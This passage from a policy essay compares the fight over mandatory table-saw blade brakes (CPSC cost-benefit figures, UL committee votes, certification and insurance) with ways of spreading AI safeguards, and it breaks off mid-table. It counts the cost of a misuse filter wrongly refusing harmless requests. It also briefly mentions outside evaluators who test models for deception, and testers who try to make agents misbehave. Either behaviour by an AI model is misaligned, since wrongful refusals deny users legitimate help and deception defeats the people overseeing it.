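CPSC took these values from a statistical model of jury awards in product liability cases. In *Public Interest Comment on The Consumer Product Safety Commission's Proposed Rule*, Miller and Yarborough (2017) objected that the awards come from an unusual set of cases. Juries award damages after finding a company liable, but many people who touch a saw blade made the mistake themselves. Most product liability cases also settle out of court for smaller amounts.

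CPSC argued that pain is hard to price because nobody buys or sells it, but that it is typically the largest part of an injury's cost and any analysis has to count it. That is a good reason to include pain, but it does less to justify pricing it from jury verdicts. Still, the verdicts would have to be very far off to change the result. Even at the high cost estimate, AIM on a bench saw would cover its cost if the true value of pain were only 11 percent of CPSC's figure.

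A stricter test excludes pain and suffering from the benefits. CPSC ran it in 2017 and found net benefits, averaged over all saw types, of $279 to $1,136 per saw at a 3 percent discount rate and minus $52 to $711 at 7 percent. Adler relied on this test when he said the rule would be cost-effective even without pain and suffering, which is right for the average saw at the 3 percent rate. For a bench saw on the 2023 numbers, the benefit without pain and suffering would be about $980, well above the low cost estimate but below the high one.

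Miller and Yarborough also pointed out, as Mohorovic had, that most buyers chose a cheaper saw. This is hard for CPSC to explain, since a buyer who believed its numbers would be turning down $3,153 of expected benefit to save a fraction of that. Adler replied that people misjudge the risk and that others pay some of the bills, which may explain part of it. But CPSC conceded in 2017 that the injured person bears most of the cost. Anyone who trusts buyers to judge their own risk will therefore find the case for a mandate much weaker than it looks from the totals.

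### Guards, other saws and changed behaviour

New saws already come with a modular guard, so AIM can only prevent the injuries that the guard doesn't. If the guard were as good as CPSC's Special Study implied, the benefit of AIM on a new bench saw would drop from $3,153 to about $670 to $850, which is within the range of costs. CPSC acknowledged that on this assumption "benefits would not be strongly negative and could be positive", but its main reply was that the flat injury trend made the assumption implausible. If the guard only halves the risk compared with the old design, AIM is still worth about $2,200 a saw. The guard would have to remove nearly four-fifths of the risk before AIM's cost exceeded its benefit, even at the high cost estimate.

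Which saws injure people matters about as much. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the US government, reported that small firms thought most accidents happened on large stationary saws in professional settings. It suggested exempting portable saws and complained that CPSC had not quantified that or any other alternative. In CPSC's 2017 study, bench saws, which are portable, accounted for 60.9 percent of injuries. PTI prefers an earlier CPSC survey in which they accounted for 10.5 percent, which would lower the benefit per bench saw to about $600. CPSC had dropped that survey as unreliable, so the higher share is probably more accurate.

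Adler thought the distinction hardly mattered. He argued that cabinet saws might injure more people only because people use them more, and that the risk per use is the same. That may be true, but owners pay for AIM per saw, so someone who uses a saw twice a year gets less protection for the same money.

The most common objection about behaviour was that people who feel safe take less care. CPSC replied that an amputation is a "dread risk", a rare but horrifying event that people still fear, and that nobody wants to touch a spinning blade even if the cut will be small. It admitted it could not predict how users would behave, but expected fewer serious injuries even if they touched the blade more often. It had no separate estimate for injuries from thrown wood.

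Higher prices could also push people towards more dangerous tools. PTI warned that some would clamp a circular saw upside down and use it as a table saw, and others might keep an old saw for longer. CPSC agreed that this would reduce the benefit, but pointed to its 70 percent scenario as evidence that the rule could lose some benefit and still justify its cost. CPSC's tables show that, at the high cost estimate, the rule gains $427 million on bench saws and deters about 297,000 buyers. To cancel that gain, those buyers would have to suffer an average of about $1,440 each in additional injury costs. Whatever they did instead would have to be roughly 40 percent more dangerous than using an ordinary table saw, on average, counting those who hired a carpenter or gave up the project. That seems unlikely, though an upside-down circular saw could easily be that dangerous.

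Miller and Yarborough noted one cost that CPSC mentioned but left out of its total. The lightest saws would have to become much heavier, perhaps doubling in weight, and contractors carry them from job to job. If the extra weight cost a contractor even $100 a year in lost time, it would add about $850 over the saw's life, so for some professional users it could cost more than the cartridges.

PTI says an outside reviewer, whom it does not name, estimated that the rule would cause a net loss of $388.3 million a year. According to PTI, the reviewer put injury costs at least 50 percent below CPSC's figure and thought CPSC had underestimated the costs of compliance and higher prices by 60 to 80 percent. Halving the benefits in CPSC's tables and adding 80 percent to its highest costs only brings the net benefit close to zero, so the reviewer must have made even more pessimistic assumptions. CPSC's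 August 2025 *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* listed "unnecessary costs" among the reasons for dropping a group of rules that included this one. Even after correction, the 2023 numbers don't support calling AIM's costs unnecessary unless the guard works far better than the injury trend suggests or pain is given almost no value.

### A break-even test for a misuse filter

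Nobody can estimate the yearly cost of the harm an AI misuse filter is meant to prevent, which is the first figure in the bench saw calculation. CPSC had a smaller version of this problem in 2017, when it had no reliable data on which types of saw caused the injuries. It used a break-even analysis, as it had already done for off-road vehicles. Staff calculated how many injuries the rule would have to prevent to cover its cost, rather than estimating its benefit. For one year's sales of bench saws, the break-even point was 1,437 to 3,116 injuries prevented over the saws' lifetime.

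Staff then tried four guesses about how injuries were divided among types of saw. If every saw carried the same yearly risk, the rule would prevent 8,330 to 19,192 bench saw injuries, far more than needed to justify its cost. The number of bench saw injuries prevented fell slightly short only under the most lopsided guess, that a cabinet saw was about 40 times as dangerous as a bench saw. Adler said that guess defied common sense.

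The same method works for a filter, using figures that are purely illustrative. Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year to build and run, and that the harm it guards against, say a biological attack, would cost $10 billion. The filter covers its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of the attack by at least

$50 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.005,

or half a percentage point. A filter that stops half of such attacks would therefore need a starting probability of at least 1 percent a year. One that stops a tenth of them would need 5 percent.

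The cost to users whose harmless requests the filter blocks should be added to the $50 million. Anthropic's filter refused about one request in 2,000. On a service with a billion requests a day, that would be about 180 million refusals a year. If nearly all were wrongful and each cost the user ten cents, they would add $18 million. At a dollar each, they would add more than $180 million, and the filter would have to lower the probability by 2.3 percentage points to break even. Lost answers can easily cost more than the computing, and developers could measure that cost much better than the risk of an attack.

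Both objections about behaviour also apply to AI filters. An attacker blocked by a filter may switch to an open-weight model without one, so the filter lowers the probability of harm only to the extent that that model is less useful to the attacker. A developer that trusts its filter may also release a more capable model than it otherwise would. That may be a reasonable trade, but part of the filter's benefit is then new abilities rather than reduced risk.

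### Where the probability could come from

If a type of attack has never happened, it would take about 600 years without one to rule out a yearly chance of half a percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing that a filter had lowered the chance would take even longer. The models also change every few months, so last year's record reflects a different risk from today's.

Other regulators have faced the same gap. The US Department of Homeland Security has often published break-even figures for anti-terrorism rules, stating how many attacks of a given size a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost and leaving readers to judge whether that was plausible. Economists writing about AI have mostly taken a probability from expert opinion. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compared AI with Covid-19. He estimated that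 the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and noted that many experts think the danger from advanced AI is at least that large. Using ordinary values for a human life, he concluded that spending at least 1 percent of output a year to reduce that danger could be justified. The arithmetic is sound if the experts are right, but they have no injury record on which to base their estimates either.

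A more useful approach is to break the probability into parts that people can argue about separately. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 people a year seriously attempt an attack, and that help from an unfiltered model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000. The model then adds about 1.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, and a filter has to remove a third of that to justify its $50 million cost. Police and intelligence agencies may know something about the number of attempts. Experiments in which novices try laboratory tasks with and without a model provide evidence about how much the model helps, and tests with hired attackers provide evidence about how much of that help the filter blocks. Each of these numbers is uncertain, and multiplying them makes the result more uncertain still, but a critic can at least say which one is wrong.

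The size of the assumed harm needs the same scrutiny. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, the filter has to lower its yearly probability by only 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. Almost any filter would pass that test, including a useless one whose developer claims a small benefit. A very large harm is a good reason to spend money on safeguards in general, but to choose between them, a regulator needs evidence of how much each one reduces the risk per dollar.

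Crisis response in chatbots is closer to the saw case, because the harm is common enough to count. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so a crisis-response system that cost $50 million a year would have to prevent about four deaths a year, or a larger number of serious injuries, to justify its cost.

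## Getting the safeguard into an industry standard

A safeguard can reach most new products without a law if the industry's voluntary standard requires it, which is how the modular guard spread across bench saws. The brake's supporters tried this route before they petitioned the government. According to CPSC's *Table Saws* (2008), the Underwriters Laboratories (UL) panel for electric tools first met in February 2003, two months before Gass's petition. It received two proposals about table saws, one to require every saw to detect and react to contact between a person and the blade, and the other to require a riving knife, as on European saws. UL added the riving knife to its standard in January 2005 but did not add contact detection. The panel voted down active injury mitigation (AIM) in 2015 and again in 2016.

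### Who votes on a standard

A consensus standard is one that a panel of outside volunteers has approved by more than a simple majority, after a period for public comment. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that run these panels and sets rules for fair procedure. One of these organisations is UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), UL's standards-writing arm. It has more than 500 panels with over 4,300 members, according to ULSE's *Get Involved in a Technical Committee*.

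Under ULSE's current procedures (ULSE, 2025), the chair of a panel chooses its members from applicants. The chair is usually a ULSE employee with no vote. Each voting member belongs to one of eight interest categories: producers, suppliers and retailers, testing and standards organisations, local enforcement officials, other government bodies, commercial users, consumers, and a general category for academics and other experts.

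A company normally gets one vote. A trade association that represents manufacturers counts as a producer, and a consultant hired to represent a company counts in that company's category. No category may hold more than half of the seats. ULSE aims for no more than a third, which ANSI has historically treated as the limit for safety standards. Not every category has to be present, so a panel can satisfy these rules with no consumers on it.

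Makers hold many of the votes mainly because they have the most reason to take part. They know the product, own test laboratories and can pay an engineer to spend days reading drafts. A hobby woodworker can apply for a consumer seat but has to do the same reading unpaid, and the chair may remove members who keep failing to vote. More members also share the makers' interests than the categories suggest. Retailers and parts suppliers count separately from producers but earn money from the same saws. Testing laboratories sell their services to the makers. A limit on producers' seats therefore doesn't ensure that the rest of the panel is independent of the makers, though these members may well vote against them on a given question.

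### How a proposal passes or fails

ULSE's staff send a proposal to the panel's members, who vote and comment online. The public can comment too. For example, the committee that writes standards for industrial woodworking machinery opened a 45-day comment period in July 2026 (Woodshop News, *Public Comment Period Open for Industry Safety Standards*, 2026).

ANSI's rules require the organisation running the panel to consider every objection and try to resolve it. If the objector still isn't satisfied, the other members see the objection and can change their votes. ANSI would accept, for example, a threshold where a majority of members vote and two-thirds of those who don't abstain vote yes. Canadian committees for electrical products also need two-thirds approval, and members who vote no must explain why and have the panel discuss their reasons, according to Electrical Industry's *Developing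 Safety Standards for Electrical Products Referenced in the CE Code*.

Someone who loses can appeal, but mostly on the ground that the panel broke its procedures. In its latest revision, ULSE removed a type of appeal for technical questions.

A two-thirds threshold lets any group with more than a third of the votes block a proposal. If 21 members vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, so eight members can stop it. A category with a third of the votes has seven and needs only one ally, while a category with close to half can block any proposal on its own. The threshold is useful because buyers and inspectors trust a standard partly on the grounds that no single company could have pushed it through. But it also made it easier for SawStop's competitors to keep SawStop's product out of the standard.

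### The guard and the brake before the same panel

| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | Riving knife in UL 987 | Adopted, with a deadline of January 2014 for saws already certified |
| 2007 | Modular guard in UL 987 | Adopted, with a deadline of January 2010 |
| April 2015 | AIM in UL 987 | Failed, 7 votes to 14 |
| April 2016 | International table saw standard as UL 62841-3-1 | Passed, 15 votes to 2 |
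| April 2016 | AIM, as an addition to either standard | Failed, 5 votes to 12 |

The modular guard had an advantage from the start because a joint venture of the leading saw makers had designed it. CPSC notes that the guard reached the market in 2007, the year UL 987 was revised to require it. The revised standard followed the makers' design quite closely. It no longer allowed a hood and required one barrier above the blade and two at the sides. Saws with both the guard and the riving knife were widely available by 2008, about six years before the riving knife deadline for older models.

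UL supported AIM, but the industry did not. In June 2011 UL said it would write a requirement to reduce injuries from blade contact, and a working group met regularly for the next four years. UL circulated a first draft in April 2014, and agency staff supported it in a letter (CPSC, 2014). The panel voted in early 2015, with only a third of the votes in favour. Staff wrote again for that vote and enclosed investigations of five accidents on saws that already had the riving knife and modular guard. They could only send letters because agency rules barred staff from voting on such panels until early 2016.

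UL tried again in February 2016 with a proposal that gave makers of different types of saw different amounts of time to comply. Paul (2016), the CPSC engineer in charge of the project, urged the panel to accept it and agreed that bench saw makers might need longer. The yes vote fell to 29 percent. In both years, seven members would have had to change sides for the proposal to reach two-thirds.

During the same weeks, the panel voted on the International Electrotechnical Commission's international standard, which required a modular guard and a riving knife, much like UL 987. If the same 17 members voted on both proposals, at least ten of them approved the international standard and rejected AIM, so they weren't opposed to revising the table saw standard in general.

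According to CPSC, the attempts failed because the table saw industry objected to making AIM part of the standard at all and believed the requirements were not sufficiently developed.

The complaint about the drafting had some basis in 2015. The proposal required an artificial finger with the right properties to trigger the saw, but UL didn't publish its report on what those properties should be until March, after the vote had opened. UL fixed much of this in the 2016 version, which specified the conductive probe and its circuit and allowed other probes for saws that detect a hand by sight or heat. The improved draft still received two fewer votes in favor, on a lower turnout, so the objection to requiring AIM at all probably mattered more than the drafting.

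Patents gave panel members another reason to hesitate. Under ANSI policy, a standard should not depend on a patent unless the owner promises to license it on reasonable terms. In 2014 UL asked SawStop which of its patent claims a saw maker would need to comply. According to the Power Tool Institute (PTI), SawStop declined to say and reserved all its rights. A member who thought AIM worked well could still have voted no until SawStop promised to license any patents the standard depended on.

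CPSC's account gives only vote totals, not individual votes, but the totals suggest that the saw makers did not defeat AIM on their own. If producers cast no more than half of the 21 votes in 2015, at least four of the 14 votes against came from other categories. If they cast no more than a third, at least seven did. ANSI's limits apply to seats rather than votes cast, so this inference could be wrong if many of the other members did not vote.

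SawStop sued the makers under antitrust law, alleging that they had rigged the process by controlling UL's panels and voting as a bloc, as Midpage's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015) recounts. The trial court dismissed the claim, and an appeals court agreed that SawStop had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy to manipulate the standard, according to Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015). In Midpage's summary, the court treated the conduct SawStop described as lawful advocacy. The appeals court revived a separate claim that the makers had jointly refused to license the technology, but SawStop lost that claim in 2018 because it had sued too late, as Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018) reports. The courts never ruled on the 2015 and 2016 votes because SawStop filed its complaint before they took place.

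Makers can violate antitrust law by packing a vote on a standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association just to vote against plastic electrical conduit at its annual meeting. The conduit lost by four votes, and the Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict against Allied Tube stand. By comparison, a saw maker who sits on a panel under its ordinary rules and votes against a competitor's product runs a fairly low antitrust risk.

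The panel treated the guard and AIM differently mostly because of who would gain and who would pay, and evidence about finger injuries could do little to change that. The makers had designed the guard themselves, it added little to the price of a saw, and no competitor could charge royalties on it. AIM would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws, forced the makers to redesign their products and possibly made them pay SawStop. SawStop also alleged that the makers feared lawsuits, since an injured customer could ask why other companies' saws lacked a feature that one maker had shown to be practical. A vote to require AIM would have made that question harder to answer.

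### A test method that nobody has to use

In July 2017 UL published its probe test as a separate recommended practice, UL RP 3002. Makers and independent laboratories may use the test, but the table saw standard doesn't require it. UL told CPSC that it published the procedure because it believed active technology would further reduce injuries and make saws markedly safer.

RP 3002 puts no pressure on uninterested manufacturers, but it kept some of the working group's effort from being wasted, because a school, insurer or state legislature that wants to require AIM can now cite an existing test. Publishing a test is also much easier than winning a two-thirds vote to make it compulsory, so advocates of a new safeguard can reasonably start by publishing one.

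UL has kept revising its table saw standards without adding AIM. In 2019 it moved table saws out of UL 987 and into UL 62841-3-1. It then added a new table saw section to UL 987 for stationary and fixed saws, dated 30 September 2025, the day after CPSC's withdrawal of its proposed rule took effect. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026), which the testing company wrote for its clients, lists the changes. They include a bar on oversized blades, an arrow showing which way the blade turns, and a label telling users to keep their hands out of the line of the blade, but not AIM. Makers of already certified saws don't have to do anything unless they modify the saws after March 2027.

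### How a modest standard can hold off a stronger rule

A weak standard can be worse for a safeguard's supporters than no standard, because CPSC has to find the existing standard inadequate before it can write a stronger rule. Before 2007, the agency could have compared AIM with a hood that everyone agreed was awkward, but once UL 987 required the modular guard, CPSC had to show that this newer guard was also inadequate.

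The long life of a table saw makes this worse, since saws with the old guard stay in use for decades after the standard changes. If a regulator had to wait until all of them were replaced before judging the new guard, a new requirement every twenty years or so could put off a federal rule forever. CPSC didn't accept that it had to wait, but the change in the standard let the makers argue that it did.

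All of this could have happened in good faith. The makers argue that the voluntary process was working, and parts of their argument are convincing. The panel added a riving knife and a better guard within about five years of its first meeting, and the industry adopted both early. CPSC, by contrast, worked on the problem from 2003 to 2025 and never issued a rule. Government rules can also become outdated. CPSC noted in 2017 that federal workplace regulations still required a hood over the blade, the design that UL 987 had ruled out ten years earlier.

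PTI also has its own accident figures. It compared 485 accidents on saws with the old guard, reported between 1994 and 2002, with 193 on saws with the new modular guard, reported between 2007 and 2021, and calculated that the modular guard cut the rate of blade contact by a factor of 3.5. These figures probably depend heavily on how many injured customers reported their accidents, which may have changed a lot between the two periods, and the hospital data show no fall of that size. PTI also cites a CPSC survey in which 71 percent of users preferred the modular guard to the old one or to no guard, a believable result.

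The makers' argument for the standards process is stronger on speed than on results, because the process was fast when they agreed with a change but could not impose one they opposed. Someone promoting a safeguard that costs the industry little and that no one company owns should probably start with the standards panel. If the safeguard is expensive or belongs to a competitor, they may spend years there and end up with a new standard that makes the regulator's job harder.

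### AI standards in late 2026

The main AI standards are mostly about how a company manages risk. They don't set a result comparable to a 3.5 millimetre cut.

| | What it sets | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standards for the AI Act (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21) | Mostly processes, for high-risk systems | National standards bodies, with larger countries counting for more | Due April 2025; by late 2025 the target was the end of 2026 |
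| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management process | National standards bodies, one vote each | Published December 2023 |
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | A management process | NIST staff, after public comment | Published January 2023 |

JTC 21 is a joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Companies that follow the finished standards will be presumed to meet the matching parts of the AI Act. The first draft to reach public comment, on quality management, came out on 30 October 2025, six months after the whole set was due. The delay was one reason the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

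National bodies vote on the standards, but experts in working groups write the text, and most of these experts come from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 JTC 21 members it examined worked for companies or consultancies, while fewer than a tenth represented civil society. As with table saws, this is probably because companies can pay people to attend.

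To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft that passes its first vote can be published without the usual second vote. They also gave the six most delayed drafts to small groups of experts. Skipping the second vote removes one point at which a minority could block a standard, but it leaves less time to catch mistakes.

Setting a single pass mark would be hard for JTC 21 even if every member wanted one. Its standards have to cover software that screens job applicants, grades exams and helps to run power grids, and an error rate that is acceptable for one use may be too high for another. The drafters can tell a company to choose a measure, test against it and publish the outcome. That is better than nothing, but it lets the company decide what result is acceptable.

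ISO/IEC 42001, written by a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, requires less. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Under the standard, an organisation must write an AI policy, assess its risks and the effects on other people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does these things. A company could follow every step, decide that an unreliable misuse filter was an acceptable risk, and still keep its certificate.

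The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes its guidance without a panel, so no group of companies can vote it down. Congress gave NIST two years, from January 2021, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and it finished almost exactly on time. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends six improvements for the next version, drawn from the nuclear industry. They include records of how a company weighed one risk against another and guidance on avoiding "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. These would make the framework stricter, but they all concern governance and documentation rather than how well a safeguard has to perform.

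NIST has also worked on more specific guidance. In January 2025 it issued a second draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models, in which it advises developers to estimate and measure the risk but doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Because NIST's guidance is voluntary, it can publish without the industry's agreement, but companies can also ignore it.

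### Where a measurable AI standard could come from

Of the five safeguards compared here, the halt control seems closest to a measurable standard. The AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and human oversight is one of JTC 21's ten subjects. JTC 21 could set a maximum stopping time for each kind of use. Such a limit would be easy to test and wouldn't depend on anyone's patent, so it would have a better chance in a committee than AIM did. Companies whose agents act through other firms' computers might still object that they can't guarantee a stopping time.

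Content marks already have a detailed technical specification, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It sets rules for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. A tester can check whether a record follows those rules, but the specification doesn't require companies to attach one.

The closest thing to RP 3002 for misuse filters and crisis response is a voluntary benchmark released in December 2024 by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests of AI systems. Its prompts cover twelve categories of hazard, including indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. Each test is a single prompt, so a standards body would have to add tests with long conversations and skilled human attackers before it could set a credible pass mark.

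Developers could also use management standards to argue against stronger AI rules, as manufacturers used the modular guard to argue against AIM. A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can tell a legislature that the industry already follows a recognised standard, and Texas already gives companies that follow NIST's guidance on generative AI a defence in some enforcement cases. Kierans and colleagues think US courts could use NIST's framework to judge whether a developer took reasonable care, which they see as a benefit. That may make careless companies behave better, but it would be less helpful if a court took good paperwork as proof that a filter worked.

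AI makers have a weaker position in Europe than saw makers have in the United States. The AI Act itself creates the duties, and the standards only describe a way to meet them, so blocking a standard does not remove the duty. If the standards bodies produce no standard, or an inadequate one, the Commission can write its own common specifications.

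## Making certifiers, insurers and buyers require it

A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid even if no law requires the product to meet it. A laboratory tests products against the standard and lets makers print a mark on those that pass. Employers, electrical inspectors, shops and insurers then reject products without the mark, some because the law obliges them to and others because it suits their business. They can promote only what the standard already contains, so they helped spread the modular guard but did very little for the brake.

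### How a mark gains force

A saw maker pays a laboratory such as UL Solutions, UL's testing company, to test samples against the table saw standard. If the samples pass, the maker may use the laboratory's mark. The laboratory keeps inspecting the factory to check that new saws match the samples, and it can withdraw the mark if they don't.

| Who asks for the mark | Why they ask | Force |
|---|---|---|
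| Employers | Federal workplace rules | Binding on employers |
| Electrical inspectors | State and local electrical codes | Binding where a state or city has adopted the code |
| Sellers in some states, such as North Carolina | State law on the sale of electrical goods | Binding on sellers |
| Retail chains | Their own terms for suppliers | Commercial |
| Insurers | The conditions and prices of their policies | Commercial |

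Workplace rules create the strongest requirement for certification. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use approved electrical equipment, which for most factory-made products means equipment certified by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory". OSHA decides which laboratories qualify and for which standards. It allows other routes to approval for custom-made machines and for equipment that no such laboratory certifies. The rule covers saws used by contractors, but it doesn't reach hobbyists, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission placed about two-thirds of the saw injuries at home.

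Electrical codes have less influence on saws. The National Electrical Code is a model text that has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, and it mainly governs wiring and permanently connected equipment. An inspector approving a new workshop may look for a mark on a cabinet saw wired into the building, but won't see the bench saw the owner buys a month later.

So retailers probably matter most for bench saws. A retail chain that requires a certification mark from every supplier doesn't have to judge each saw itself. Insurers have a similar reason to rely on marks, and they helped create the system. Fire insurers paid for UL's early work in the 1890s because they wanted to know which electrical devices might burn down the buildings they covered.

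Certification can become a requirement quickly when the standard contains the remedy. After a series of hoverboard fires in 2015, UL published a standard for the boards' batteries and electrical systems within months. CPSC staff warned in February 2016 that they would consider boards defective if they didn't meet the standard, and large retailers made certification a condition of sale. CPSC had not written a rule, though its warning presumably influenced the retailers.

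### Why the UL mark didn't bring the brake

A certifier enforces what the standard requires. The table saw standard has never required active injury mitigation (AIM), so a saw without it could carry the UL mark, and millions did. UL itself wanted AIM on every saw. The tool reviewer Stuart (2024) reported in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* that UL told CPSC "we strongly support this proposal" in comments on the 2023 draft rule. The Power Tool Institute (PTI), the saw makers' trade group, told the agency to rely on the existing UL standard instead.

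UL Solutions could not have fixed this by refusing to certify saws that lacked AIM, because the makers could have gone to Intertek or another recognised laboratory, passed the same standard, and sold to the same employers. Competition between laboratories helps keep testing cheap, but it also prevents any laboratory from demanding much more than the standard requires.

A buyer can ask for more, as Oregon State University did when it chose saws with the brake for its wood labs. There seems to be no national count of schools, employers or insurers that insist on the brake. The sales evidence is also thin. A commenter on Stuart's article who claimed to own a tool store wrote that SawStop outsold the store's other brands four to one. The claim covers only one store and doesn't show whether anyone required its customers to buy the brake.

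Schools have a stronger reason than most buyers to pay for AIM, because hundreds of beginners may use the same saw. Insurers stand to save less than the injury figures suggest, because a workers' compensation policy covers medical bills and part of the lost wages but generally not pain and suffering, which makes up 69 percent of CPSC's injury costs. The remaining costs come to about $127 a year for an average bench saw, and AIM would prevent about $115 of that. Even if the insurer passed on that $115 as a discount, the buyer would need roughly six to ten years to recover the price difference that PTI quotes between a SawStop jobsite saw and other professional models.

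A contractor whose saw runs all day would justify a larger discount, but $115 is small compared with the cost of sending someone to check which saw a small firm uses. For injuries at home, a health insurer pays many of the bills but has no practical way to know whether the customer owns a saw. Insurance could have encouraged large workshops to adopt the brake, but it was unlikely to influence hobbyists much.

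### Certificates and insurance for AI

The closest thing AI has to a common safety mark is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. Corporate customers can ask for the certificate in their purchasing questionnaires, much as retailers ask for a UL mark, but the certificate covers how a company manages AI rather than the results.

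AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, wrote it for AI agents and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. The standard covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Auditors examine a company's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The testers repeat their tests at least every quarter, which suits a product that changes every few months.

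Tying the certificate to insurance gives the certifier a reason to be strict, because an unsafe AI agent could lead to claims. It also gives the certifier a reason to approve customers, because each one pays premiums. The fire insurers behind UL had the same mixed motives, but they could look up which devices had caused fires. AI insurers have few claims to learn from, so for now the price of a policy is weak evidence of how safe the agent is.

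Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, has offered insurers optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. An exclusion doesn't require a company to adopt any safeguards, and the company may go without cover. But if its customers or lenders insist on insurance, it has to find a specialist insurer, which can demand tests before agreeing to cover it.

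This pressure should work best for harms that are fairly common and cost less than the policy limit, such as an agent leaking customer records or giving expensive wrong advice. It works badly for catastrophes. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Suppose an insurer had $300 million at stake in an attack that would cost $10 billion. A misuse filter that lowered the yearly probability of the attack by half a percentage point would save society an average of $50 million a year, but save the insurer at most $1.5 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to insist on a filter that cost more than $1.5 million a year.

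In their comparison with nuclear power, Kierans and colleagues suggest a different incentive. A federal body would certify developers that document their safety decisions well, and certified developers would get a cap on their liability. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what US nuclear operators owe after an accident. They also cite research in which insurers, credit rating agencies and courts judged nuclear operators on how well they were run, not only on whether they met the legal minimum. A cap could persuade developers to accept inspections they would otherwise resist. But it would also remove part of their reason to prevent the largest accidents, so it makes sense only if certification requires safeguards that work as well as good records.

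### Governments as buyers

A government can set conditions on what it buys without regulating what companies sell to other customers. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, and make sure people can intervene. Under these instructions, an agency must turn down a product it cannot test or control, unless an official grants a waiver. Suppliers might build the necessary controls into the version they sell to everyone, since maintaining two versions costs money.

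In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended a blunter condition, barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using these models, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

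The proposal isn't law, but it shows how far a purchasing condition might reach. A software company that wanted federal work might drop Chinese models everywhere, because keeping them out of only some projects is awkward. But the proposal would exclude models by country of origin, regardless of their safeguards, so an American open-weight model with its safeguards removed would still qualify. A ban may help with the chairs' concerns about security and dependence on China, but it would do little to spread any particular safeguard.

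Buyers can also press for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either, but argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. When Anthropic refused to give way in late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which put pressure on other defence contractors to drop Claude.

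Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff a few days later that they "don't get to weigh in" on particular military strikes, according to a partial transcript quoted by the technology site Techdirt.

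The exceptions were contract terms rather than a device like a filter, and a government has a reasonable claim to decide how its own military operates. Still, the dispute suggests that purchasing can discourage AI safeguards as well as spread them. Unlike any customer that saw makers faced, a large AI buyer may treat a safeguard as a defect and threaten a supplier's other sales if it refuses to remove it. The supplier can then lose far more than one contract.

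### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Testing by outsiders has no recognised certification mark. In October and November 2026, it depended on contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to sign. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, sets out the terms in detail. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors.

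Apollo Research and Transluce both test AI models for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research describes its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
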